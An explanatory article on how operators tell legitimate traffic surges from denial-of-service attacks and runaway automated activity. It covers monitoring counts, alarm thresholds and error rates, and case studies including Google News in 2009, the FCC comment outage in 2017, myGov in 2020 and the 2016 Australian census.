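# Telling legitimate traffic surges from attacks and runaway activity

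## What a traffic monitor measures and how it can be wrong

Most internet services run a traffic monitor, a program that counts incoming traffic and plots it over time. Operators want to know about sudden rises because traffic beyond a service's capacity slows it down or takes it offline. A steep rise on the chart has three possible explanations.

A surge may be a flash crowd, in which many legitimate users suddenly request the same thing at once, as when readers rushed to news sites on September 11, 2001. In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (2002), Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich trace the name to a 1971 science fiction story in which thousands of people use teleportation to go back and watch the same historical events. A surge may also be a denial-of-service attack, a deliberate attempt to make a service unusable, often by flooding it. A distributed attack, or DDoS, comes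 from many machines. The remaining possibility is runaway activity, in which automated systems keep triggering more activity, producing a surge that user demand doesn't justify and no attacker intends. Known forms are worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), mail loops (automatic replies that set off more automatic replies) and retry storms (repeated attempts at failed requests that cause more failures).

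The borders between these three kinds of traffic are not sharp. Somebody writes and releases a worm, and Jung and colleagues counted the Code Red worm of 2001 as an attack. Clayton's *The Rising Tide* drew nearly the same three-way division, with a middle group of traffic from badly designed devices that was "not malicious per se, but not necessarily legitimate either". That group is wider than runaway activity in the strict sense, since some of the devices simply sent requests too often. Moore's *Automatic E-Mail Responses* (2004) records an engineers' name for self-triggering mail, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several others and each of those sets off the same bug.

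A small overload can start a retry storm. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests. Now 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300, and so on, although user demand hasn't increased. Even if demand then drops to 9,000 requests a second, the storm may continue, because rejecting requests also takes work and can keep the server overloaded.

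Legitimate users, attackers and automatic retries all appear as a rise on a chart of requests per second. The mobile game Pokémon GO had all three kinds of surge after its launch in the summer of 2016. Its developer, Niantic, had tested its systems at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but the launch brought nearly fifty times that estimate, according to Google's *Managing Load*. A SYN flood followed, an attack that opens connections and never completes them, so that the server runs out of memory for real ones. Niantic then moved the game to a larger Google load balancer, a system that spreads requests over many servers. Demand was 200% higher than anyone had previously observed, and the servers slowed down. Both the load balancer and the app on players' phones retried requests. Bursts of quick error messages synchronized the phones' retries, which arrived in spikes of 20 times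 the previous worldwide peak.

### What the monitor counts

O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on Google's practice, lists the usual quantities as query counts and types, error counts and types, and processing times. Network equipment counts bytes and packets instead. Many routers summarize these in flow records, which give the start time, duration, packet count and byte count of each exchange between two machines.

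The choice of count matters because different counts of the same traffic can lead to different conclusions. Householder, Manion and colleagues (2001) note in *Managing the Threat of Denial-of-Service Attacks* that most network devices reach their packet limit before their byte limit. Attackers therefore often send floods of very small packets, which may make a router fail while barely changing a chart of bytes. A request count is the same whether one client sends a thousand requests or a thousand clients send one each, though the two patterns suggest quite different causes. Counting distinct clients distinguishes them. A count of errors shows that the service is in trouble but doesn't identify the cause.

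Every count also covers some interval, and a spike much shorter than that interval barely changes the average. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (Ihle, Zink and Menth, 2026) discusses microbursts, spikes that typically last tens to hundreds of microseconds and can still make a network drop packets. Suppose a link with a capacity of 100 gigabits per second is completely full for 100 microseconds. It carries 10 megabits in that time, which adds only 0.01% of capacity to a one-second average. Common monitoring tools sample at intervals of seconds, so an operator would see that packets were lost but not why.

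A monitor's location also affects what it counts. During the Pokémon GO overload, Niantic's front-end servers received so many connection attempts that they refused some, and the refused ones never appeared in the count of inbound requests. The count therefore understated demand when demand was highest. Google and Niantic both concluded that they should measure load as close to the user's device as possible.

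### From a count to an alarm

A monitor decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the current count with a baseline, the traffic expected at that time if nothing unusual is happening. The threshold is the level, or the distance from the baseline, at which the monitor raises the alarm. A simple rule raises an alarm whenever the current count *x* is greater than 3*b*, where *b* is the baseline. If the baseline is 2,000 requests a second on a Tuesday morning and 300 on a Sunday night, the thresholds are 6,000 and 900. The rule works well only if *b* is accurate, which is why seasonal forecasts matter so much.

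Householder and colleagues, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, an incident-response organization, advised sites to establish in advance what their normal traffic looks like. Their example of a good indicator is a thousandfold rise in ping packets, the small messages that test whether a machine is reachable. A jump that large stands out against nearly any baseline, but detecting smaller surges requires a more exact baseline, and exact baselines go out of date. In *Tanchun*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary web traffic from January 1 and January 8, 2024. They computed four statistics for each pair of communicating machines, and these differed between the two days by 34% on average. The number of flows changed by 70%, but the number of packets changed by only 14%. New Year's Day is unusual, and the figures describe pairs of machines rather than a whole site's traffic, but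 a baseline built from the first day would have fitted the second badly.

Any threshold allows two errors. The monitor can stay silent during a harmful event, or raise an alarm when there is none.

| | Harmful event | No harmful event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | *A*: detected event | *B*: false alarm |
| **No alarm** | *C*: missed event | *D*: correct silence |

If the letters stand for the number of cases in each cell, four quantities follow:

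- Detection rate = *A* / (*A* + *C*), the share of real harmful events that raise an alarm.
- False alarm rate = *B* / (*B* + *D*), the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision = *A* / (*A* + *B*), the share of alarms that are real.
- Base rate = (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*), how common harmful events are among all the cases examined.

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more cases, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can be low when harmful events are rare, even if the monitor rarely flags harmless cases.

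These figures mean little without a definition of a case. If each case is a one-minute check, a monitor examines 1,440 cases a day, and a false alarm rate of 1% gives about 14 false alarms a day. If each case is a whole day, the same rate gives one false alarm in a hundred days.

According to the O'Reilly chapter, false alarms can also cause missed events, because people who receive too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them. Google's engineers therefore keep their alerting rules simple and distrust systems that learn thresholds automatically. They do keep rules that detect unexpected changes in the rate of user requests, because these rules catch a severe and specific problem very quickly.

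It is not obvious whether an alarm about a flash crowd should count as a false positive. Someone watching for attacks would say it should, because the crowd is benign. But a crowd can take a site down as thoroughly as an attack can, and Householder and colleagues thought such false positives were still useful because they draw attention to a problem that needs it. A volume monitor may be quite good at detecting that something is happening but unable to identify what it is.

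### Why volume does not settle the cause

A request's legitimacy depends on the purpose behind it. A web request names a page and carries some technical details about the sender, but has no field for the sender's reasons. Jung and colleagues called the difference between a flash crowd and an attack "semantic" and added that this doesn't help in telling the two apart automatically. Handley and Rescorla (2006), in *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, went further, saying that in principle nobody can distinguish a sufficiently subtle attack from a flash crowd. They still thought defense was useful, because subtle attacks are usually harder to mount than crude ones, and a defense can force attackers to be subtle.

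Official lists of symptoms have the same problem. *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, lists an unreachable website, a congested network, crashing servers, high processor use and heavy traffic to a single page as signs of a possible attack. A popular announcement can produce all of these. Many requests from one address are less typical of a crowd, but they can still be legitimate. Jung and colleagues found that some unusually busy clients in one of their crowds were proxies, machines that fetch pages for others.

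Every method for telling legitimate surges, attacks and runaway activity apart relies on indirect evidence. Operators can check where requests come from, particularly whether those networks have used the site before. They can also look at what is requested, since a crowd's interest usually spreads over many pages, some far more popular than others, while attack programs often request the same few files. People send requests more slowly when a site slows down, whereas many attack programs keep a fixed pace. An outside event, such as a broadcast or a disaster, may explain the timing of a surge, but an attacker can strike while a real crowd is present.

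What an operator can learn from traffic data depends on how they group it. Li and colleagues compared five real attacks recorded by a commercial filtering service with harmless traffic from a different network, because the service had kept no harmless traffic of its own. Individual flows from the two sets overlapped heavily. When the flows were grouped by pair of source and destination addresses, attackers differed from ordinary clients much more than ordinary clients differed from one another. The overlap is the firmer result because it appeared even though the two sets came from different networks, which should have made them easier to separate. The difference in networks may also explain some of the gap between attackers and ordinary clients in the grouped data.

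Even a distinctive traffic pattern can have more than one explanation. The University of Wisconsin (2003) reported that on May 14, 2003, a flood of packets began to arrive at its public time server, which tells other computers the correct time. The packets seemed to come from many addresses, yet all carried the same source port number, 23457. The staff took the shared number as a sign that a careless attacker was forging addresses, and they blocked the traffic. A month later the flood was still growing. They let a little of it through and found well-formed requests from real addresses, many of which were sending about one request per second. Staff at two other universities traced the requests to home routers made by Netgear. A programmer had written both the port number and the address of Wisconsin's server into the routers' software.

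### What the operator does next

Wisconsin's staff correctly recognized that something harmful was happening but misidentified it. The two-by-two table has no cell for that mistake, and its consequences depend on how the operator responds. An operator can add capacity, make requests wait in a queue, challenge senders to prove they are human (usually with a CAPTCHA puzzle), block some of the traffic, or stop a process that is generating it.

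| Response | If it is a flash crowd | If it is an attack | If it is runaway activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add capacity | Serves the users | Pays to serve the attacker | May feed the loop |
| Queue | Users wait, and some give up | Attack requests take up places | Buys time, unless waiting triggers retries |
| Challenge | Delays people and turns some away | Stops simple bots | Stops programs, useful ones included |
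| Block | Shuts out the users themselves | Works if the filter is accurate | May end the surge or make it worse |
| Stop a process | Ends something people want | Does little if the machines belong to others | Removes the cause, if the operator controls it |

Adding spare capacity is the response least affected by misjudging a surge. Householder and colleagues noted that when a site plans spare capacity, it doesn't matter whether future surges will be malicious. Adding capacity is riskier when software makes the decision. An autoscaler is a program that adds servers as load rises. Google describes one reacting to a bug that uses up processor time without doing any work. The autoscaler keeps adding servers until the whole quota is gone. Google's engineers recommend an upper limit and a kill switch. Attackers can also exploit autoscaling. Ihle and colleagues describe "Yo-Yo" attacks, which send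 periodic bursts to make a system repeatedly grow and shrink.

Queues delay responses even when the diagnosis is correct. In Google's example, each request takes 100 milliseconds to process and a full queue holds ten times as many requests as the server can handle at once, so a new request takes 1.1 seconds. When the wait grows to several seconds, people reload the page, and the server then processes requests whose answers nobody will read.

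A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when it leads an operator to block traffic. Blocking a legitimate crowd denies users service, just as an attack would. This does less harm if the server is already past its limit, since it must then drop some requests anyway, and Jung and colleagues proposed filtering suspicious clients in that situation. With runaway activity, the result of blocking depends on how the senders react when they get no reply. Clayton reports that CSIRO, the Australian research agency, was receiving time requests from about 85,000 routers made by SMC Networks, which normally sent requests a few times a day. When CSIRO blocked them, the routers began sending requests twice a minute.

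The Netgear routers behaved in a similar way. Each one asked for the time every second until it received an answer, then waited a minute or longer before asking again, so the block at Wisconsin kept every affected router asking once a second. The university's total inbound traffic had normally peaked at about 40,000 packets per second. A month after the block, the routers alone were sending more than 250,000. Netgear had made about 700,000 of the devices, and neither the company nor the university expected the routers' owners to install corrected software. By August 2003 the university was trying to answer the requests.

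## Public demand blamed on attackers: Google News, the FCC and two Australian sites

Wisconsin's staff mistook faulty routers for an attacker, and a crowd is just as easy to mistake for one. Between 2009 and 2020, Google's software misclassified traffic from the public as an attack, and a US regulator and an Australian minister each blamed attackers for such traffic. By contrast, the attacks on Australia's online census, which failed in 2016, were real, but they were small and most of the outage had other causes.

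These incidents involve two kinds of mistake. A misclassification happens when a program's rule labels legitimate requests as an attack. If the same program can also block or delay requests, users feel the effect within seconds. In a misattribution, a person, often an official, gives others a wrong explanation of a surge. This doesn't block requests, but it can last much longer because correcting it requires somebody to check the evidence and contradict a colleague or a superior.

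### Google News, June 2009

On the afternoon of June 25, 2009, reports spread that the singer Michael Jackson had suffered cardiac arrest in Los Angeles, and then that he had died. Queries on Google News began to spike at about 2:45 p.m. Pacific time, according to Krazit's *Google Thought Jackson Traffic Was Attack*. For about 25 minutes, some people who searched the site got an error page with the message that "your query looks similar to automated requests from a computer virus or spyware application" and that Google couldn't process it for the moment. AFP's *Google News mistakes Jackson queries for attack* (2009) adds that users could continue to their results by solving a CAPTCHA on the page.

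Google's own timing is slightly different. *When Heavy Web Traffic Hurts* (Boulton, 2009) quotes a Google product director, R.J. Pittman, who said searches began to increase at around 2:00, rose steeply by 3:00 and leveled off at about 8:00. The earlier time may mark the first signs of the rise. Nobody published exactly when the error page first appeared. If it came with the spike at 2:45, it was gone by about 3:10, shortly after searches for Jackson peaked. Search volume took hours more to settle, and Google reported no further trouble, so it evidently had enough capacity for the traffic and failed only in misclassifying part of it.

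Google didn't publish the rule its software applied. In a blog post quoted by AFP, the company blamed the size of the spike, but its error page referred to the query itself. Both may have mattered, because the queries were unusually alike. The Benton Institute's *News of Jackson's death breaks Web records* reports that the first wave was "millions and millions" of users searching for "Michael Jackson died". Later queries varied more, but phrases about his cardiac arrest or a possible hoax helped fill more than half of Google's list of the 100 most-searched phrases that day.

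Jackson's fans sent near-identical requests at the same time, much as a network of infected computers does when following one person's instructions. The fans did so because they had all heard the same rumor and wanted to check it. Visitors to an ordinary website can spread out over its pages, but there are only a few natural ways to ask a search engine for a single fact. US investigators later examining the FCC's outage looked for three signs of a coordinated attack: identical requests, large waves of simultaneous activity and identical user agents (the text with which a browser identifies itself to a site). The crowd on Google News came close to showing the first two. It probably didn't show the third, since people were searching from many kinds of computer, and Google recorded one of its largest spikes ever in searches from phones.

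The best evidence that the spike came from a crowd was the news itself. The reports that explained it were appearing in Google News, the same service that was rejecting the queries. Comparing the surging search terms with the day's headlines would have suggested a legitimate cause but not proved one, because an attacker can copy a popular phrase. Google's staff corrected the mistake. McGee (2009), in *Michael Jackson's Death*, quotes a spokesman, Gabriel Stricker, who called the episode "an all-hands-on-deck moment" that lasted until the company established that its first assessment was wrong.

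Some services that didn't mistake the crowd for an attack did worse than Google. AOL's instant messaging service went down for about 40 minutes. Messages per second on Twitter doubled the moment the story broke, and the service slowed. Yahoo News received four million visitors between 3:00 and 4:00 p.m. and a record 16.4 million that day, but McGee mentions no outage there. Google made some users solve a puzzle before they could read the news, though it never said how many, or how many gave up. Slowing people down with a puzzle might have kept a service close to its limit running, but Google seems to have had capacity to spare, so the delay achieved nothing.

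### The FCC's comment system, May 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, takes public comments on proposed rules through an online system. In April 2017 it invited comments on a plan to roll back net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. On the evening of Sunday, May 7, the television program *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* criticized the plan and urged viewers to comment, giving them web addresses that redirected to the FCC's site.

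The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Information Security* (2020) that one of the FCC's contractors measured a 3,116% increase in traffic between May 7 and May 8, to about 32 times the earlier level. The system became unavailable early on Monday morning, and the contractor's software sent automatic alerts about a spike in network traffic. That afternoon the FCC (2017) published a statement by its chief information officer, David Bray, who blamed several distributed denial-of-service attacks. He described them as "deliberate attempts by external actors" and said these actors hadn't been trying to file comments themselves.

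Bray also said in private that he was nearly certain. Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018) quotes an email he wrote the same day, after colleagues had asked whether the program might be responsible. He said he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders had deliberately tied up the server. He wrote that Oliver's video had "triggered the trolls", and that normal people couldn't manually file a comment in less than a millisecond over and over again. When the FCC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later asked what this confidence was based on, the answer was that many hits on the site hadn't led to a comment and that the supposed bots were coming from cloud providers.

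Neither observation distinguishes attackers from an audience. Viewers who follow a link to a page that won't load produce many hits and no comments, and each retry adds more hits. An address at a cloud provider suggests that a program sent the request, but the program could have been legitimate, since the FCC's system had an interface meant for programs. The millisecond argument works only if the same sender made the successive requests. When thousands of people use a site at once, requests from different people can easily arrive that close together. Counting requests per client would have tested the argument. The comments themselves arrived far more slowly. GAO gives a peak of about 249,000 on May 8, which averages one every third of a second.

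The Inspector General's office published its report in August 2018. Its staff had expected to review Bray's analysis and the logs behind it, but found that no analysis existed and that logs "were not readily available", so they relied on other evidence. Traffic had spiked when the program aired and again when its links appeared on social media. A security contractor who had been able to evaluate the traffic told them that most of it was "flash traffic", another name for a flash crowd, along with problems caused by the system's own design. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the investigators on their search for the three signs of coordination listed above. They found none, and the FBI had no intelligence about an attack. They did find some anomalous activity, but it was tiny compared with the viral traffic and, in their view, had no measurable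 effect.

Later tests of the comment system support this explanation. In June 2017 FCC staff found that it became unstable at 500 simulated simultaneous users. A popular television program could easily send that many people to a website at once, so the outage can be explained without an attacker. On July 12 the system accepted at least 1.4 million comments without a reported disruption, more than five times as many as accompanied the May failure. By December staff had improved it to handle more than 3,000 simultaneous users.

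The investigation still had gaps. The Inspector General couldn't completely rule out individual attempts at an attack, partly because so little technical evidence was available. In Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*, a friend of Bray's said the investigators had never contacted him. That headline goes further than the findings. The Inspector General's report called the claim "a rush to judgment" at best. Investigators had suspected three officials of lying to Congress, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

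The claim stood for fifteen months, at first partly because of poor communication. A representative of the program had emailed the FCC's media office about the coming segment, but the office decided not to reply and nobody told the IT staff. Tony Summerlin, a contractor advising the IT staff, told investigators that Bray was furious when he found out. He also said he had argued at length with Bray over blaming "external actors" in the press release. Yet according to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, both Summerlin and Bray's acting successor later reaffirmed the attack story. Pai also said that some people who worked for Bray had disagreed with him or had questions, but hadn't felt comfortable speaking up.

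The claim became more detailed as the FCC repeated it. In June 2017 Pai sent two senators answers that he said Bray had prepared. The answers described cloud-based bots whose rapid automated requests had crowded out other visitors, and cited an analysis of the logs. In late July, according to GAO, the FCC's technology officials tried to assess whether anyone had acted maliciously. They looked for foreign addresses, dropped comments, traffic from networks of hijacked computers, and duplicate comments, but concluded that they didn't have enough information or adequate tools to decide. The comment system didn't store a sender's internet address with the comment, so staff would have had to match times in a separate server log to connect the two.

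The FCC didn't correct its public account. When Gizmodo reported that the agency had no written analysis of an attack, a spokesman called reports that it lacked documentation "categorically false". The agency had also told the senators that the FBI agreed the event was not a "significant cyber incident", which was the FCC's reason for not informing the Department of Homeland Security. Two FBI employees told the Inspector General that they couldn't confirm this account of the conversation, and that the FBI didn't classify attacks as significant or insignificant.

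The FCC never treated the event internally as an attack. It didn't classify the event as a security incident or prepare the documents its procedures required. Its engineers added server capacity within days and spent the next few weeks making the software faster, both suitable fixes for an overloaded system. They restored the service on May 9 and 10, although it remained slow. Bray's mistake therefore probably did little to prolong the outage. The lack of warning may have done more harm, since the Inspector General thought technical staff might have prevented or reduced the failure if they had known about the program beforehand. The misattribution mainly damaged the FCC's credibility. The agency gave Congress false information, and investigators spent more than a year on a question that a few days' work on the logs might have answered in May 2017.

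### Australia's myGov, March 2020

Stuart Robert, Australia's government services minister, made a similar claim during the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic and withdrew it in under two hours. The government had ordered businesses to close, and many people who had never claimed welfare benefits now needed to apply for them through myGov, the national portal for government services. In iTnews' *DDoS attack blamed for myGov issues*, Robert said the agency that runs the portal had raised its capacity over the weekend "from an average 6000 concurrent users" to 55,000. On Monday the site locked thousands of people out, and that afternoon Robert said it had suffered a "significant" distributed denial-of-service attack.

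He soon gave Parliament a different account, which The Canberra Times' *Queues form outside Centrelink as myGov hit by cyber attack* quotes. He said 95,000 people had been using myGov at once at 9:40 that morning, which had triggered the DDoS alarms and slowed the system. That number was 1.7 times the portal's limit. The Canberra Times' *MyGov website crashes amid virus pandemic* also quotes him as saying the alarms showed "no evidence of a specific attack".

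The alarm misclassified the surge as an attack, and Robert then wrongly blamed an attack by repeating the alarm's label as a finding. A "DDoS alarm" that responds to volume is easy to misread in this way, because volume alone can't show whether traffic is an attack. Robert didn't say at what level the alarm was set. If the agency had left it at a level suited to 6,000 users when it raised the capacity, even the influx it had prepared for would have set the alarm off.

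When Robert reported an attack, he already had strong evidence of a surge in legitimate demand. In the same remarks, he said the government had been preparing for a large influx of people new to the welfare system, an influx it had caused by closing their workplaces. Gizmodo Australia reports that he later told a radio station he "probably should have waited for the investigation before jumping the gun". He also said he hadn't expected to need capacity for 100,000 users.

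The next day's traffic left little doubt that public demand was the cause. iTnews' *myGov still stalling even after capacity tripled to 150,000* reports about 123,000 concurrent users and rising early on Tuesday morning. The portal was still struggling even though the agency had nearly tripled the limit overnight. The head of the agency confirmed to a Senate inquiry the following month that no attack had taken place, according to iTnews' *Minister's myGov DDoS attack claim ruled out once and for all*.

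With the site overloaded, thousands lined up outside the offices of Centrelink, the welfare service, on a day when the government was closing cinemas and schools to keep people apart. The false claim of an attack contributed little to this, since it lasted less than two hours and doesn't appear to have influenced the engineers. If they had acted on it and blocked the traffic, they would have shut out the applicants.

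Robert withdrew his claim quickly because he received an account of the alarms within hours and was willing to contradict himself in Parliament. The FCC had no comparable analysis.

### The Australian census, August 2016

Many Australians quickly doubted Robert's story because of an earlier, well-known failure of a government website. On August 9, 2016, millions of households were due to complete the national census, most of them online. The online form, which IBM ran for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, became unavailable that evening and stayed offline for more than 40 hours. People could naturally have assumed that too many users had logged on at once and that the talk of attackers was an excuse.

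The bureau could show that public demand had not overwhelmed the census site because it had a forecast, a known capacity and a live count of completed forms. The next morning, the responsible minister, Michael McCormack, said in the Australian Treasury's *Joint Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2016) that submissions had peaked at 150 forms per second. The system could handle 260. According to a Senate inquiry report, the Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*, demand at 7:00 p.m. was growing in line with the bureau's model. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's cyber security adviser, led the government's review of the failure. In a submission to the inquiry, summarized in Computerworld Australia's *How 2016 Census failure unfolded*, he also rejected the idea that people filling in forms had overwhelmed the site.

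The Senate report and the minister's account give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 9, 10:08 a.m. | Traffic jumps for 11 minutes and the form goes down for about five |
| 11:46 a.m. | A second attack begins; four minutes later IBM's block on foreign traffic stops it |
| 4:58 p.m. | Firewalls stop a third, modest increase |
| 7:28 p.m. | A fourth attack begins, and by 7:33 the form is unavailable |
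| 7:43 p.m. | IBM tries to restart the system, and one router comes back without its settings |
| 8:09 p.m. | At the bureau's request, IBM prevents people from starting new forms |
| 10:26 p.m. | IBM has restored the system, but the bureau keeps it closed |
| August 11, 2:29 p.m. | The form reopens |

The fourth attack was small, at about 1.5 gigabits per second by the Senate report's estimate. Vocus, a network company whose link from Singapore carried some of the traffic, measured a peak of 563 megabits per second there and said the industry wouldn't consider this significant. But the attack kept opening new sessions, which used up the memory of one of the two routers IBM used to connect the census system to the internet. Like the SYN flood against Pokémon GO, it did more damage than its volume in bytes would suggest.

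IBM's main defense, which it called "Island Australia", was to have its two internet providers, Telstra and Nextgen, block all traffic from abroad. This was sensible up to a point, since nearly everyone who had to complete the census was in the country. It also didn't require judging whether a surge looked like a crowd. The block failed in the evening, and the companies never agreed on why. IBM said the Singapore link had stayed open and all the attack traffic had come through Nextgen. Nextgen replied that it had used the settings IBM tested successfully on August 5, and that attack traffic had appeared on both providers' links. The senators said they couldn't determine who was right.

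A configuration error made things worse. Each router could have carried all of the expected census traffic alone. When IBM restarted them to clear their memory, the one connected to Telstra failed to load its settings. That left only the Nextgen connection, which was full of attack traffic. IBM took an hour and twenty minutes to restore the Telstra connection. Beforehand, it had only simulated a router failure, and it told the senators that switching the router off and on would have exposed the fault. McCormack had described this at the press conference as a hardware failure in which a router became overloaded.

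At almost the same moment, an IBM dashboard showed a false spike in outbound traffic, and some of IBM's staff feared that somebody was stealing census data. No census data had left. The dashboard was designed to receive a report of traffic volume every 60 seconds, but during the attack the reports covered varying periods, and the dashboard still plotted each one as a single minute's traffic. If a system steadily sends out 600 megabytes a minute, a report covering five minutes contains 3,000 megabytes, and the dashboard plots a fivefold spike although the flow hasn't changed. The senators also heard a suggestion that some of the outbound traffic was performance data and logs that IBM's own system was sending to a data center overseas.

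This was a false alarm during a real attack, and the attack made it more believable. The software drew the wrong graph, and the people watching it mistook a measurement problem for a theft. They had evidence against a theft, because the system encrypted census answers in transit and in storage, and only the bureau held the keys. The bureau told the senators that it had been confident all along that there was no breach. But neither the bureau nor IBM could explain the spike, and the bureau wanted to be able to assure the public that the data was safe.

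MacGibbon told the senators that the census had ultimately gone offline because the bureau chose to close it, not because of the attack. Yet he also wrote in his submission that the fourth attack had made the form unavailable. Both statements are accurate if they refer to different parts of the outage. The attack and the router fault account for the first three hours, and the bureau's caution for the remaining 40. The false alarm explains only part of those 40 hours. David Kalisch, the head of the bureau, said the bureau received the assurance about the data's security sometime after 3 a.m. on August 10. The form then stayed closed for about another day and a half while the bureau arranged a working backup for the routers and better protection against another attack.

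MacGibbon supported the delay, arguing that reopening the site and having it fail again would have been worse. The senators called the decision to close it "entirely correct" given what the bureau knew that evening. That is hard to dispute for the first night, since nobody could yet explain the outbound traffic. The longer closure depended on the judgment that a second outage would damage public trust more than a long first one.

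Public statements about the attack were misleading. McCormack told reporters that "this was not an attack, nor was it a hack", but in the same remarks described a large-scale attempt to deny service. He apparently wanted to assure people that nobody had broken in. MacGibbon, standing beside him, called it an attack, compared it to parking a truck across somebody's driveway, and said it was no bigger than those the government's systems regularly faced. The minister had denied a real attack and exaggerated its size, so a listener could reasonably have concluded that the government was hiding a failure to prepare for demand.

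The bureau did fail to prepare for a surge in telephone calls. It had forecast 1.6 million calls to its inquiry service, but by September 8 people had tried to call 3.2 million times, and staff had answered 1.1 million of those calls. Worries about fines had already increased demand before census night, and the website's failure led more people to call. The bureau had decided in advance to ask excess callers to try again later, which may have added to the number of attempts.

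The census failure cost the bureau 30 million Australian dollars more than it had budgeted, according to iTnews' *Census outage to cost ABS $30 million*. That came out of the 100 million the bureau had expected to save by moving the census online. Kalisch apologized for "poor judgments" in the bureau's preparations in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* (2016). IBM also apologized and reached a confidential settlement with the government. The Australian Treasury's *Statement on the MacGibbon Review* (2016) reports that more than 96% of households still completed the census, about the same share as in 2011.

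Weak testing was an important cause. MacGibbon's review, quoted in techpartner.news' *ABS should split from IBM after Census fail, says PM's cybersecurity adviser*, found that the bureau had never asked an outside company to verify the protection against attacks and had instead accepted IBM's assurances. The bureau did hire outsiders to test whether the site could cope with legitimate demand, and that part of the system worked.

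Nextgen had offered IBM a more discriminating defense, a service that learned a site's normal traffic and filtered out departures from it. IBM rejected it for several reasons, including a fear that it might interfere with the way the census system shared work among its servers. The service also needed four weeks to learn normal traffic, and traffic in the weeks before a census is very different from traffic on census night. IBM worried that the service would classify the peak as an attack and said that Nextgen shared this concern. Google's software had made that mistake in 2009, but turning people away would have been far more serious on census night. The block on foreign traffic avoided that risk but caused false alarms of its own, because some Australian providers route their customers' traffic through other countries. The census site's password reset also depended on traffic from overseas.

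After the outage, IBM adopted Nextgen's service. The senators thought this cast doubt on the claim that the service had been unsuitable. IBM answered that the threat had changed, since everyone now knew how the census site was being defended. The traffic had also changed, because the census-night peak was over by the time the form reopened. IBM had feared that the service would mistake that peak for an attack.

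## Web server logs of two crowds and several attacks

A filter's ability to avoid the mistake IBM feared on census night depends on how much crowds and attacks differ in a server's records. Jung and colleagues compared the two in 2002 using web server logs, which list each request's time, sender address and requested file, and found four differences. Later researchers have repeated parts of the comparison, but have had few recordings of real crowds.

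### The nine logs

Two of the logs recorded crowds. One came from a website where viewers of a popular television show could play along. It received 13.0 million requests in 24 hours, 9.2 million of them in 100 minutes around the broadcast. The other came from a site with running results of Chile's presidential election in December 1999, where 2.4 million of 2.6 million requests arrived within 282 minutes. The television crowd took more than an hour to reach its peak of 6,719 requests per second. The Chilean crowd was smaller but reached half its peak rate in about 40 seconds.

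Two more logs covered about eight weeks of password guessing in 2001. Jung and colleagues admitted that password guessing isn't strictly denial of service, but a server should discard such requests too. In most cases a single address sent 600 to 1,000 requests a minute. The other five logs recorded the Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft web servers with an overlong request that exploited a programming flaw. Each infected server then sent the same request to other machines.

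| Event | Requests | Clients (addresses) | Client clusters (networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television crowd | 9,245,399 | 34,349 | 8,689 |
| Chilean crowd | 2,385,811 | 18,281 | 1,507 |
| Password guessing, two logs | 439,585 and 377,330 | 241 and 16 | 185 and 14 |
| Code Red, largest log | 35,657 | 11,092 | 6,155 |
| Code Red, four smaller logs | 28 to 192 | 28 to 192 | 28 to 186 |

The events differ greatly in size. At its peak, the television site received as many requests every five or six seconds as the largest Code Red log contains in total. The smallest log shows 28 attack requests over eight hours. Code Red didn't need volume to do damage because it exploited the flaw in the software, and no volume monitor would have mistaken these attacks for a crowd. The logs can still be used to study how the senders differed, as Jung and colleagues wanted to do.

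### Grouping addresses into client clusters

Few of the addresses in any of these events had visited the site before, so an address's history is little help in telling a crowd from an attack. Jung and colleagues therefore grouped addresses on the same network into client clusters. They used a method from *On Network-Aware Clustering of Web Clients* (Krishnamurthy and Wang, 2000), which relies on the tables that internet routers use to forward traffic. These tables list blocks of addresses, each with a prefix, the leading bits that all addresses in the block share.

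The method collects many such tables, finds the longest prefix that matches each client's address, and puts addresses with the same longest prefix into one cluster. For example, 12.65.147.94 and 12.65.144.247 both match a 19-bit prefix. An address has 32 bits, so that block contains 2¹³ (8,192) addresses. The addresses 24.48.3.87 and 24.48.2.166 both match a 23-bit prefix and form another cluster, in a block of 512 addresses.

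A simpler method would group addresses that share their first 24 bits, but it would split up the first pair above and combine some unrelated networks. Krishnamurthy and Wang cite three addresses that differ only in their last number but apparently belonged to three separate organizations. When they checked samples, the simple method failed in more than half the cases, while over 90% of the clusters from routing tables passed.

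Clusters vary greatly in size. In a one-day log from the 1998 Winter Olympics, Krishnamurthy and Wang found 59,582 clients in 9,853 clusters. The largest cluster had 1,343 clients, but more than 95% of the clusters had fewer than 100.

### How the crowds and attacks differed

Jung and colleagues called a cluster old if it had sent requests to the site before the surge. Old clusters made up 42.7% of the clusters in the television crowd and 82.9% in the Chilean one. For the four Code Red logs that also contained ordinary traffic, they reported overlaps with earlier clusters of 0%, 0.6%, 1.8% and 14.3%, although their summary gives the range as 0.6 to 14%. They attributed the difference to network size. Most visitors to a popular site come from large networks, where somebody has probably visited before, whereas an attacker uses whatever machines can be hijacked.

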